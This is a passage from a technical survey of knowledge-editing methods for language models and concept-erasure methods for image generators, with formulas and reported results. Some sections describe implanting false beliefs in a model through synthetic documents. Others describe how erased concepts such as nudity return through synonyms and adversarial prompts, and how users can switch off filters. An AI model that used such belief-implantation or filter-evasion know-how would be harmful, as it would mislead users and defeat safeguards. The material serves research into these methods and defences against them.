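projects any vector onto the unused directions. Since $PK_0 = 0$, a change of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, and the outputs for all the sampled keys stay exactly as they were. (The equality is only approximate in practice, because few eigenvalues are exactly zero.) The term that protected old keys can then go, and the update becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^\top P\,\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

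Here $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier, so that new edits do not overwrite them. The identity matrix $I$ keeps the update small. $P$ does not depend on the edits, so it has to be computed only once.

The two-dimensional case makes the cost visible. With $C = \text{diag}(4,1)$, both directions are in use and no such edit is possible. Suppose one raises the cut-off so that the second direction counts as unused. Leaving out the $I$ term, the projected edit gives

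$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,1)$ now returns $(3,1)$ and the output for the common key $(1,0)$ does not change, but the output for $(0,1)$ moves by 2, more than under ROME. So the method needs a layer with many nearly unused directions, and it does not protect the outputs for keys that do rely on them.

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the original prompts and 94.2 per cent of the rewordings, against 65.7 and 64.7 per cent for MEMIT. They report an average gain of 36.7 per cent over the best earlier methods across models and measures. However, accuracy on neighbouring subjects in Llama 3 fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. The proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged covers only the sampled keys, and the neighbours' keys probably extend into directions that the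 sample hardly used.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code and got almost the same editing scores, including 69.0 per cent on neighbouring subjects in Llama 3. They could not reproduce the scores for generated text. On the measure of whether generated text fits the new fact, Llama 3 scored 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper, and the text was often incoherent. They traced part of the problem to the code that generates text, but could not determine whether the edits also contribute.

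Their tests on other models show that the formula depends on assumptions about the network. AlphaEdit scored 99.8 per cent on the original prompts in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the token's vector, which alters the change the editor calculated. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this causes the low score. AlphaEdit also failed in Phi-3, at 48.9 per cent, but that result is harder to interpret. The unedited Phi-3 already ranked the false answer above the true one in 46.4 per cent of cases, compared with 7.8 per cent for Llama 3, which suggests that the test does not work properly on Phi-3.

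### One objective behind all three

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, put the three editors into one formula by giving each error term its own weight:

$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

With both weights finite, this is MEMIT. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts become exact requirements, as in ROME. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the outputs for the old keys cannot change, as in AlphaEdit. The editors weight the same two errors differently, but none of them removes the conflict between the errors. EMMET applies ROME's exact requirement to whole batches, so batch editing does not require MEMIT's compromise.

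The formula also shows what goes wrong when facts arrive one at a time. An editor that protects only the original keys is free to undo its own earlier edits. AlphaEdit's $K_p$ term guards against that, and the efficacy it reports holds up at 2,000 edits, though Suresh and Hariharan found it down at about 49 per cent by 5,000 on every model they tested. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives a step that, after every edit, gives the matrix one would get by computing all the edits so far in a single batch. Rearranged, it reads

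$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v - W_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1kk^\top$$

with $A_0 = \lambda_2K_0K_0^\top$. The factor $(v - W_jk)$ is the error that the current matrix makes on the new fact, and $A$ keeps a running total of every key so far, old and new, so the editor doesn't have to store the earlier facts themselves. The keys and target values have to come from the original model, which the editor must therefore keep. The equivalence is exact only if the method edits one layer, or several layers independently. MEMIT's way of passing the remainder from layer to layer breaks it.

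With this step, editing with the MEMIT objective remained stable through 10,000 single edits in Qwen3-8B. On CounterFact, the edited model ranked the new answer first for 91.3 per cent of the original prompts, a stricter test than the one Meng and colleagues used. But it did so for only 49.0 per cent of the rewordings, and it kept its old output on just 8.8 per cent of the prompts whose output should not have changed. Most of this loss was already present after 1,000 edits, when the figures were 54.4 and 11.3 per cent. On ZsRE, an older set of real questions and answers, the edited model did much better on rewordings, at 84.5 per cent. Matching the batch solution therefore removes the instability of sequential editing, but the result can be no better than the batch solution.

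### Editors that learn to edit

MEND, the editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, made De Cao and colleagues' idea of a trained editing network practical for larger models. It starts from the gradient, the weight change that one step of ordinary training on the new fact would make. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the input to the layer and the error signal at its output. MEND's network transforms these two vectors instead of the whole matrix, which may have millions of entries, and multiplies the results to get the update. MEND doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which vector stands for the subject, or to search for $v$.

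The editor's performance depends on the edits it was trained on. In Meng and colleagues' tests on ZsRE, a MEND network trained on general text succeeded on 75.9 per cent of the original prompts and 65.3 per cent of the rewordings. One trained on ZsRE itself reached 99.4 and 99.3 per cent, outperforming ROME on rewordings. A network trained on CounterFact reached 100 and 97.0 per cent on that dataset, but its edits also changed answers about neighbouring subjects, where accuracy was 5.5 per cent.

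Such an editor also learns on an unedited model, and each edit takes the model further from that state. MEND's accuracy on ZsRE was 0.9 per cent after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in Fang and colleagues' test. RLEdit, a successor from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train the editor on whole sequences of edits, so it learns on models that earlier edits have already changed. UltraEdit, from the same year, also starts from the layer's input and the gradient, but it drops the trained network and solves for the weight change directly, which makes it similar to MEMIT.

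### Added memory and retrieval

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE attaches a list, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry pairs a key, which is the layer's internal state on a question that needs correcting, with a new value. When a later input produces a state close enough to a stored key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the model runs as before. ROME also describes a layer in terms of keys and values, but GRACE keeps them in an actual list whose entries can be inspected and deleted. The distance limit for a match is hard to set, because a narrow limit misses rewordings of the question and a wide one also affects questions about other things.

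WISE stores new facts in added weights instead of a list. It copies a feed-forward matrix, trains the facts into the copy, and uses a routing rule to choose between the two matrices for each input. To keep facts from overwriting each other, it trains groups of edits into different parts of the copy and merges them afterwards. Fang and colleagues describe it as an attempt to escape the trade-off between retaining an edit and generalising from it.

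Retrieval is the simplest of these methods. It stores the new fact as text, searches the store for each question, and adds what it finds to the prompt. With "The Space Needle is in Paris" in the prompt, the model answers accordingly. This method needs no access to the weights, and a fact can be withdrawn by deleting its text from the store.

| | What changes | Preparation | Cost of use | Main assumption |
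|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit** | One matrix in each chosen layer | Key statistics from sample text | A short search for $v$ per fact, nothing extra per question | The layer acts as a linear memory, and the subject's key is stable across wordings |
| **MEND, RLEdit** | Weights in chosen layers | Training an editor for each model | One gradient per fact, nothing extra per question | New edits resemble those the editor trained on |
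| **GRACE, WISE** | An added list or matrix | Choosing a layer and a routing rule | A little training per fact, a check on every question | The rule recognises which questions an edit covers |
| **Retrieval** | A store of text | A search index | A line of text per fact, a search and a longer prompt per question | The search finds the right text, and the model follows it over its own memory |

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that 10,000 edits in GPT-J took 98 seconds with MEND, about 29 minutes with plain further training, 7.4 hours with MEMIT and 12.3 hours with ROME. MEND's time excludes training its editor, and its edits had almost no effect at that scale. MEMIT averaged under three seconds per fact, and most of its search for values could run in parallel.

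Ren and colleagues point out that a direct weight change adds no computation when the model answers a question, although in their tests a simple retrieval system did better than every weight editor they tried. Another advantage is that the edit is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it. If the edit is stored in a separate codebook or text store, they can leave that out, just as users could switch off Stable Diffusion's filter, and the model will again place the Space Needle in Seattle.

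## Whether an edited model has taken in the new fact

A model can repeat an edited fact without being able to make much use of it. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may complete the editor's own sentence with "Paris" but fail to give that answer when the question is reworded, or fail to work out that a visitor to the tower should bring euros. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, used AlphaEdit to change a set of facts in Qwen3-32B. The edited model gave the new answer to 97.6 per cent of direct questions and 72.0 per cent of reworded ones. It correctly answered 17.6 per cent of questions that required using the new fact as a step toward another answer.

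Users ask questions and give instructions, so rewording includes changes of sentence form as well as synonyms. Liu and colleagues propose a method called RoSE to make joint edits of several facts about one subject work in those forms too. It drops the covariance matrix and looks for a single value that works across several sentence forms.

### Teacher forcing

Even the figures for direct questions are often too high. Many evaluations of editing use teacher forcing, a technique from training in which the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. Let $x$ be the question, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the correct answer and $\hat y_1, \hat y_2, \dots$ the model's choices. In ordinary use the model builds on its own output:

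$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x,\ \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{t-1})$$

Under teacher forcing it builds on the correct answer instead:

$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Under teacher forcing, the score is typically the share of positions at which the model's predicted token $\hat y_t$ matches the correct token $y_t$. Suppose the question is whom Grete Stern married, the answer is Horacio Coppola, and each name is a single token. If the model predicts "Walter" first, it gets the first token wrong. The tester then supplies "Horacio", the model predicts "Coppola", and it scores 50 per cent for an answer it would not have given on its own. Teacher forcing makes no difference for a one-token answer such as "Paris".

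Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took real questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and then let the model answer freely. With six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5 per cent, against about 96 per cent under the usual tests. Rates varied widely between editors, from 1.2 per cent for GRACE to 58.5 per cent for ROME and 61.1 per cent for a form of further training.

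Teacher forcing alone explains only part of this gap. In Llama 3 8B, dropping it lowered ROME's score from 98.5 to 96.7 per cent on bare questions, and from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent when instructions preceded the question. Leaving the model to end its own answers lowered the score more. On bare questions, ROME scored 95.4 per cent when testers cut the output at the length of the correct answer, but 47.8 per cent when they did not. Teacher forcing also hides this problem, because the tester feeds in the correct answer token by token and stops where it ends. One edited model's output gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then repeated his name over and over. Another model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and its output was that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

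A model that repeats Röntgen's name has arguably learned the fact, even though it can no longer finish a sentence. So 38.5 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often the edited model was usable, but probably too low an estimate of how often it had learned the fact.

### Surface compliance

Gu, Huang and colleagues tried a different test in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (April 2026). They edited 1,000 facts from ZsRE into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three editors, then gave the model multiple-choice questions. The options included the model's answer from before the edit and the new answer, and some versions added "I am uncertain". They call it surface compliance when an edited model gives the new answer to an open question but does not choose it from the options. In their example, an edited model says that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe", but goes back to its old answer,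 "New Gods", when it sees both.

They also ran a second round of edits, which replaced the new answers with false ones, and a third, which restored the first round's answers. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns show how often the model chose the answer inserted in the latest round.

| | Efficacy with teacher forcing | Efficacy without | Choice, round 1 | Choice, round 2 | Choice, round 3 |
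|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 | – | – |
| **AlphaEdit** | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| **RLEdit** | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| **UltraEdit** | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

Testing with teacher forcing gives an unedited model a score of 45.7 per cent and hides a gap of almost 20 points between AlphaEdit and UltraEdit. Without teacher forcing, UltraEdit's score fell even more steeply in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 74.2 to 23.3 per cent.

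The multiple-choice results support the paper's title for RLEdit and UltraEdit, but not for AlphaEdit, which chose the new answer about as often as it produced it unprompted. Gu and colleagues write that the other two did worse than the unedited model. Their own table puts both slightly above it. Either way the effect is small, and the unedited model's rate moved between 38 and 51 per cent in a separate check of different wordings and option orders, so differences of a few points mean little. (The unedited model can score this high because the "new" answers are mostly the true ones, which it may recognise.)

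RLEdit shows that changing the probabilities is not enough. Gu and colleagues measured the margin

$$\log P(\text{new answer} \mid x) - \log P(\text{old answer} \mid x)$$

after each edit. RLEdit's average was 8.17, which in natural logarithms makes the new answer some 3,500 times as probable as the old one, and yet the model usually did not pick it from a list. AlphaEdit's margin was larger, at 14.40, but it also shifted the probabilities of unrelated answers the most, and the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as the edits accumulated.

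The edited models also went back to their old answers under slight pressure. Gu and colleagues added a passage to the prompt that argued for the old answer and that the unedited model had written from memory. The model edited with AlphaEdit then chose the new answer 5.9 per cent of the time, down from 79.4 per cent and lower than the unedited model's 14.0 per cent in the same condition. This drop does not by itself show that the edited model failed to learn the new fact, since models tend to follow whatever their prompt contains.

 

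Even the unedited model chose the new answer 88.5 per cent of the time when given a passage that supported that answer. An irrelevant passage cut its rate from 33.7 to 17.6 per cent.

After the third round, no editor had returned to its first-round level, although the model had received the same facts twice. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a residue that conflicting edits leave in the weights. The shortfall is only three points for UltraEdit but more than 22 for AlphaEdit, though part of AlphaEdit's may come from the number of edits, which had reached 3,000 by then. When Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit, they also found that its efficacy declines over long sequences of edits.

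### Ripple effects

Moving the Space Needle to Paris should change some other answers and leave the rest alone:

| Question | Answer after the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | France | Paris is in France |
| What language do most people around it speak? | French | This holds for Paris |
| Which famous iron tower is in the same city? | The Eiffel Tower | It was in Paris already |
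| Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle, as before | Only the tower has moved |
| How tall is the Space Needle? | As before | Height does not depend on the city |
| Which city held the 1962 World's Fair, for which Seattle put up the tower? | Unclear | Either the fair was in Paris or the tower moved later |

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit, and calls the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome to France is a severe edit because it affects many other facts, such as the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city's inhabitants, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling affects few.

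The RippleEdits test set has 5,000 edits and covers facts within two steps of each change. Some questions have answers that follow from the edit by a logical rule, such as that anything in Paris is in France. Others combine the edit with a fact about the new object, or identify the edited subject indirectly. For example, after an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, a question might ask about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. The remaining questions test whether the edit holds under the subject's other names, whether Prince keeps his existing siblings, and whether unrelated facts about him, such as who his mother was, stay the same.

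The three editors that Cohen and colleagues tested in 2023 could change the fact itself but did badly on most of these criteria. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits. RippleEdits is still in use, but its scores are hard to compare because, as Park and Jo point out, it scores only the edits that pass an initial check. In their experiments, between 18 and 99 out of 100 edits passed, depending on the model and editor. An editor that fails on hard facts may therefore score well because only its edits to easy facts are counted.

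MQuAKE, another test set from 2023, focuses on chains of facts. A model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister should also be able to name the prime minister's wife. The figure of 17.6 per cent for AlphaEdit comes from a version of this set with false facts. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, as many current models do by default, AlphaEdit's success on direct questions fell from 97.6 to 35.5 per cent.

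### Editing through stories and questions

Gao and colleagues think that such edits fail because nothing in them requires the model to use the new fact. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Another model writes a short background story around the fact, for instance about how Robert Sterling became chief executive of McDonald's.
2. The model to be edited recalls related facts it already knows, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that need both. One asks for the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads.
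3. A copy of the model with the story in its prompt answers these questions, and the edited model learns to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

The last step minimises the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\ \|\ p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ the response, $c$ the story, $\theta$ the original weights and $\theta'$ the edited ones. This method answered 89.0 per cent of the MQuAKE questions correctly, compared with 17.6 per cent for AlphaEdit. The same training with direct questions instead of multi-step ones reached only 36.0 per cent, so the choice of questions accounts for most of the gain. For realistic updates, such as a new chief executive, the choice of questions mattered much less (93.8 against 88.7 per cent).

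The model rejected the false facts when it reasoned step by step, and its score fell from 89.0 to 43.6 per cent. In one case it recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, described this as "fictional" and went back to information learned before the edit. Training on the full reasoning of the copy with the story, and not just on its final answers, raised the score to 83.0 per cent. Gao and colleagues also found that the edited model occasionally applied a new fact where it did not belong.

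### Training on synthetic documents

Another approach is to present the new fact in text that resembles the model's original training data. In synthetic-document training, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the fact as established, and the model to be edited trains on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 system prompts. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

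They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, should write that temperature into code for a smart oven, and should allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness** is whether the fact survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, had it look for errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
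- **Internal representation** is whether the model's internal states treat the statement like a true one. To find out, they trained simple classifiers to separate true from false statements by those states.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and the model often picked up one consequence of a fact but not the others. Prompting led the model to use the fact widely, but the model tended to give it up when challenged. With synthetic documents, the model generally used the fact widely and kept to it when challenged, except with the most blatant falsehoods. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break up stories of several paragraphs into single statements for it. The comparison also leaves out the data and time each method needs. Each fact took 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages, whereas MEMIT needs seconds per fact.

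Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly labelled the implanted facts as true. The researchers then put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained classifiers to tell them apart. These identified most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible ones from before. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since the classifier may be detecting quirks of the synthetic texts.

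*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to get the same depth without training a separate model for each fact. It trains a model on synthetic documents with the relevant fact stated in the prompt, so that a prompt alone should later be enough to instil a new fact. This worked better than plain prompting, but in long arguments the model still abandoned the new fact more readily than a model trained on documents about that fact.

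### Which other beliefs should change

All these tests assume that someone knows what the edited model should output. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that anyone knows this. Editing a model's facts while keeping them consistent is what philosophers call belief revision, and they have not agreed on how to do it. In one classical theory, a rational agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, but there is no accepted way to identify them.

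A new fact may not determine what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the edit doesn't indicate whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places. If the moon is made of cheese, perhaps the Apollo missions brought back cheese and this was covered up. The row about the World's Fair in the table above has the same problem. What follows from a new fact also depends on what else one believes, so two models could rationally draw different conclusions from the same edit. And a bare statement that the Space Needle is in London lacks the source and context a person would use to decide whether to believe it.

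One reply is to test only consequences that nearly everyone would accept. A tower in Paris is in France, whatever one thinks about the World's Fair, and a model that places it elsewhere has failed. RippleEdits mostly does this by using fixed rules and short chains. It cannot test consequences that are only probable, such as whether a newly discovered vertebrate is venomous.

Slocum and colleagues instead have the editor decide what follows from the new fact. Before generating any documents, they write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true. For the inverse cube law, this description can state whether the length of the year changes. This removes much of the ambiguity, but it also means that the editor, not the model, has worked out the main consequences.

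Hase and colleagues set their own standard for edits, using an artificial world small enough that the correct probabilities can be calculated. They generated sentences about people and places in which some properties make others more likely, so that someone who studied at a school of architecture is probably an architect. They trained a language model on these sentences from scratch. A Bayesian model fitted to the same data gave the exact probability that each related statement should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so edits fail to carry through to related statements even when the right answer is known.

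The objection is weakest for ordinary corrections. When a company appoints a new chief executive, one can look up what else has changed. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing on events from after a model's training data ends. They also complain that nearly all evaluations test edits that turn true answers into false ones, which earlier work found easier than correcting mistakes.

They also question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. It learned from many authors who disagreed, and it may imitate whichever of them fits the context. If so, an edit might change what the model writes when imitating one author but not another. A result from Slocum and colleagues is consistent with this. Their model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly said the law was false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it.

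## Training an image model away from a concept

A fact edit specifies the replacement, such as Paris for Seattle, but the designer of an eraser has to choose what "a village by Van Gogh" should produce afterwards. The designer could accept any image that doesn't look like a Van Gogh. Alternatively, the model could draw an anchor concept, in this case an ordinary painting of a village, or the nearest permitted image, such as the same village in the same layout without his brushwork.

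The choice enters the training as a goal. Most trained erasers minimise some version of

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - g\|^2$$

where $c$ is a prompt with the target concept, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise prediction of the network in training, and $g$ is the prediction it should make instead. In Kim and Qi's general formula, $g$ is the original model's prediction for a substitute prompt. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* gives "a photo" and the empty prompt as typical neutral substitutes.

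### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues built Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, for models whose users can switch off a filter. The method needs only the name of the concept and no images. It starts from the probability that the edited model should give to an image $x$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The more an image looks like a Van Gogh to the original model, the more the formula lowers its probability. Bayes' rule turns $P(c \mid x)$ into $P(x \mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to $x$ leaves only terms that correspond to noise predictions, and the result is

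$$g = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

The term in brackets is how much the concept changes the prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds this difference, but ESD subtracts it. If the original model predicts 0.2 for one entry without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", the goal for that entry is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$ with $\eta = 1$ and $-0.7$ with $\eta = 3$.

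The training repeats these steps:

1. The copy in training receives the prompt "Van Gogh" and removes noise up to a randomly chosen step.
2. The frozen original predicts the noise in that half-finished picture twice, once with the name and once without.
3. The formula combines the two predictions into $g$.
4. A small weight change moves the trained copy's own prediction for "Van Gogh" toward $g$.

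Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such updates. Guidance then increases the effect at generation time, because it amplifies the prompt's influence on the prediction. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model's predictions of 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it combine to 2.45. If the edited model predicts 0.2 and −0.1, they combine to −2.05. Van Gogh's name now pushes the picture away from his style as strongly as it used to push toward it, without pushing it toward anything else in particular.

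In a user study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that an image was by the same artist as five real works. The artists' own works averaged 3.85, works by a similar human artist 3.16, and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. Images generated after ESD averaged 1.12, so the method did more than replace each artist's style with a similar one.

The result also depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network, so it mainly alters how the model responds to the concept's name. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x hardly affected those pictures. For nudity they wanted the wider effect,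 since many prompts that produce it never mention it. On the benchmark of 4,703 prompts, ESD-u reduced images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) argues that removing nudity does not require ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention. It speculates that negative guidance is simply a poor training goal, since other methods that use it also had trouble reducing nudity.

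Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to train ten models, each to erase one class. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of images, down from 78.2 per cent, but its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Erasing the French horn cut its recognition from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the other classes to 49.4 per cent. Recognition of churches fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent, and in some pictures the crosses disappeared while the buildings stayed. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed only from 83 to 92 per cent, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects rose from 7 to 34 per cent.

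*All but One* (2023) argues that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, a successor from the same year, tries to fix this by matching the prediction for an empty prompt. This amounts to setting $\eta$ to zero, which makes the goal 0.2 in the example. *All but One* found that this method still distorted content and shifted layouts before the concept was gone.

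### The same subtraction at generation time

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies negative guidance without any training. At each denoising step, it also computes the model's prediction for the unwanted concept and steers the image away from that concept. It is quick to deploy because it doesn't change the weights, but it adds some computation to every image, and users can leave it out, as they can a filter.

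In Gandikota and colleagues' user study, where lower scores were better, images from Safe Latent Diffusion averaged 2.00, compared with 1.12 for ESD. Entering the artist's name as a negative prompt, a common way to steer the generator away from something, gave 2.22. ESD also did better on picture quality, which is usually measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. Lower is again better. FID was 14.50 for unaltered Stable Diffusion, 13.68 for ESD-u and 16.90 for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. However, ESD-u scored 17.27 at $\eta = 3$, so its advantage depends on mild erasure.

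### Matching an anchor concept

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, have the user choose an anchor concept that is broader than the target or similar to it, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from the internet. Their method, Concept Ablation, works as follows:

1. A chatbot writes 200 prompts about cats, and the generator makes 1,000 images from them.
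2. In each prompt, "Grumpy Cat" replaces "cat".
3. The training adds noise to an image and has the network predict that noise under both prompts.
4. It then moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" toward the prediction for "cat".

The loss is

$$\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{anchor}})\big]\,\big\|$$

where sg, short for "stop gradient", means that the training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. Without it, ordinary cats could drift toward Grumpy Cat. If "painting" gives 0.3 in the earlier example, the goal for "Van Gogh" is now 0.3, whereas ESD would aim for −0.1. A second loss term trains the model on ordinary cat images, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the change could otherwise damage it. Kumari and colleagues also tried labelling cat images "Grumpy Cat" and training in the usual way, but this took longer and was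 no better.

The method takes about five minutes per concept, and its success doesn't seem to depend much on which anchor is used. For Grumpy Cat, both "British Shorthair" and "Felidae" (the cat family) worked.

Its clearest result concerns memorised images, which the generator reproduces almost exactly when given a certain caption. The anchor here was a set of reworded captions that rarely produced the copy. Across eight such images, the share of generated pictures that were near-copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 per cent.

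An anchor sets what the model draws for the training prompts, but it does not cover every other way of asking for the concept. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the model still produced his *Starry Night* from the painting's title, and they had to erase that separately. The model also sometimes got slightly worse at Monet's style. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights could train the concept back in.

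### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Developers could also use gradient ascent, which reverses the original training by changing the weights so that the network predicts the noise in images of the target concept less accurately. Kumari and colleagues tried it as a baseline, with a cap on the error and a penalty for changing the weights too much. Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss and needs no substitute concept. But a network can predict noise badly in many ways, and the loss doesn't favour those that still produce a sensible picture. With longer training, the images gradually turned into noise, and related concepts changed more than under Concept Ablation. For instance, erasing the *Star Wars* robot R2D2 also changed BB8, another robot from the films.

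Task-vector subtraction avoids training toward a bad prediction. It first trains a copy of the model to be better at the target concept, and then applies the opposite of the resulting weight change to the original:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{concept}} - \theta^*)$$

If training on Van Gogh raises a weight from 1.00 to 1.04, subtracting that change from the original weight with $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.96. Pham, Marshall and colleagues used this method in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) because other erasers often protect only against particular prompts. The subtraction isn't fitted to one wording, and they found it blocked the concept more reliably on inputs the erasure had not covered. But it can make the model's other images worse, because weights that help draw a Van Gogh also help draw other paintings. Like gradient ascent and ESD, it doesn't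 specify what should replace the concept.

### Training against the prompts that get through

An eraser trained on one word may miss its synonyms. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, used ESD to erase "nudity" and compared the network's predictions before and after. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little. The edited model still produced nudity 20.42 per cent of the time on a set of ordinary prompts that had all produced it in the original model.

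Adversarially trained erasers alternate between searching for an input that still brings the concept back and training the model to give the goal prediction for that input as well. Receler (2023), an early example, also limits the change to the parts of the picture that show the concept. AdvUnlearn (2024) replaces the concept's name in ESD's loss with the inputs it finds.

Repeated rounds of erasure damage the model, so *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) splits the process into two stages. The first uses adversarial training only to collect inputs that bring the concept back. The second erases the concept in a single round of training, with an anchor concept to limit the damage. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks that work through the prompt or its encoding. They recovered Van Gogh's style from a STEREO model at most 4 per cent of the time,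 compared with up to 32 per cent for ESD.

STEREO still reduces picture quality somewhat, which *SuMa* (2025) aims to avoid when erasing narrow concepts, such as a single kind of vehicle. SuMa builds one subspace, or set of directions, for the target concept and another for the nearest permitted concept, then trains the model to map the first onto the second. A prompt for a garbage truck then produces a semi-trailer truck. The paper reports that SuMa resists attacks about as well as STEREO.

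Every search also adds computation to training. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the text encoder's representation of a concept to guide the search, then trains only that encoder. This takes four minutes per concept.

AEGIS changes the goal as well as the inputs. It keeps ESD's formula but replaces the concept's name with an adjustable vector $c'$:

$$g = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

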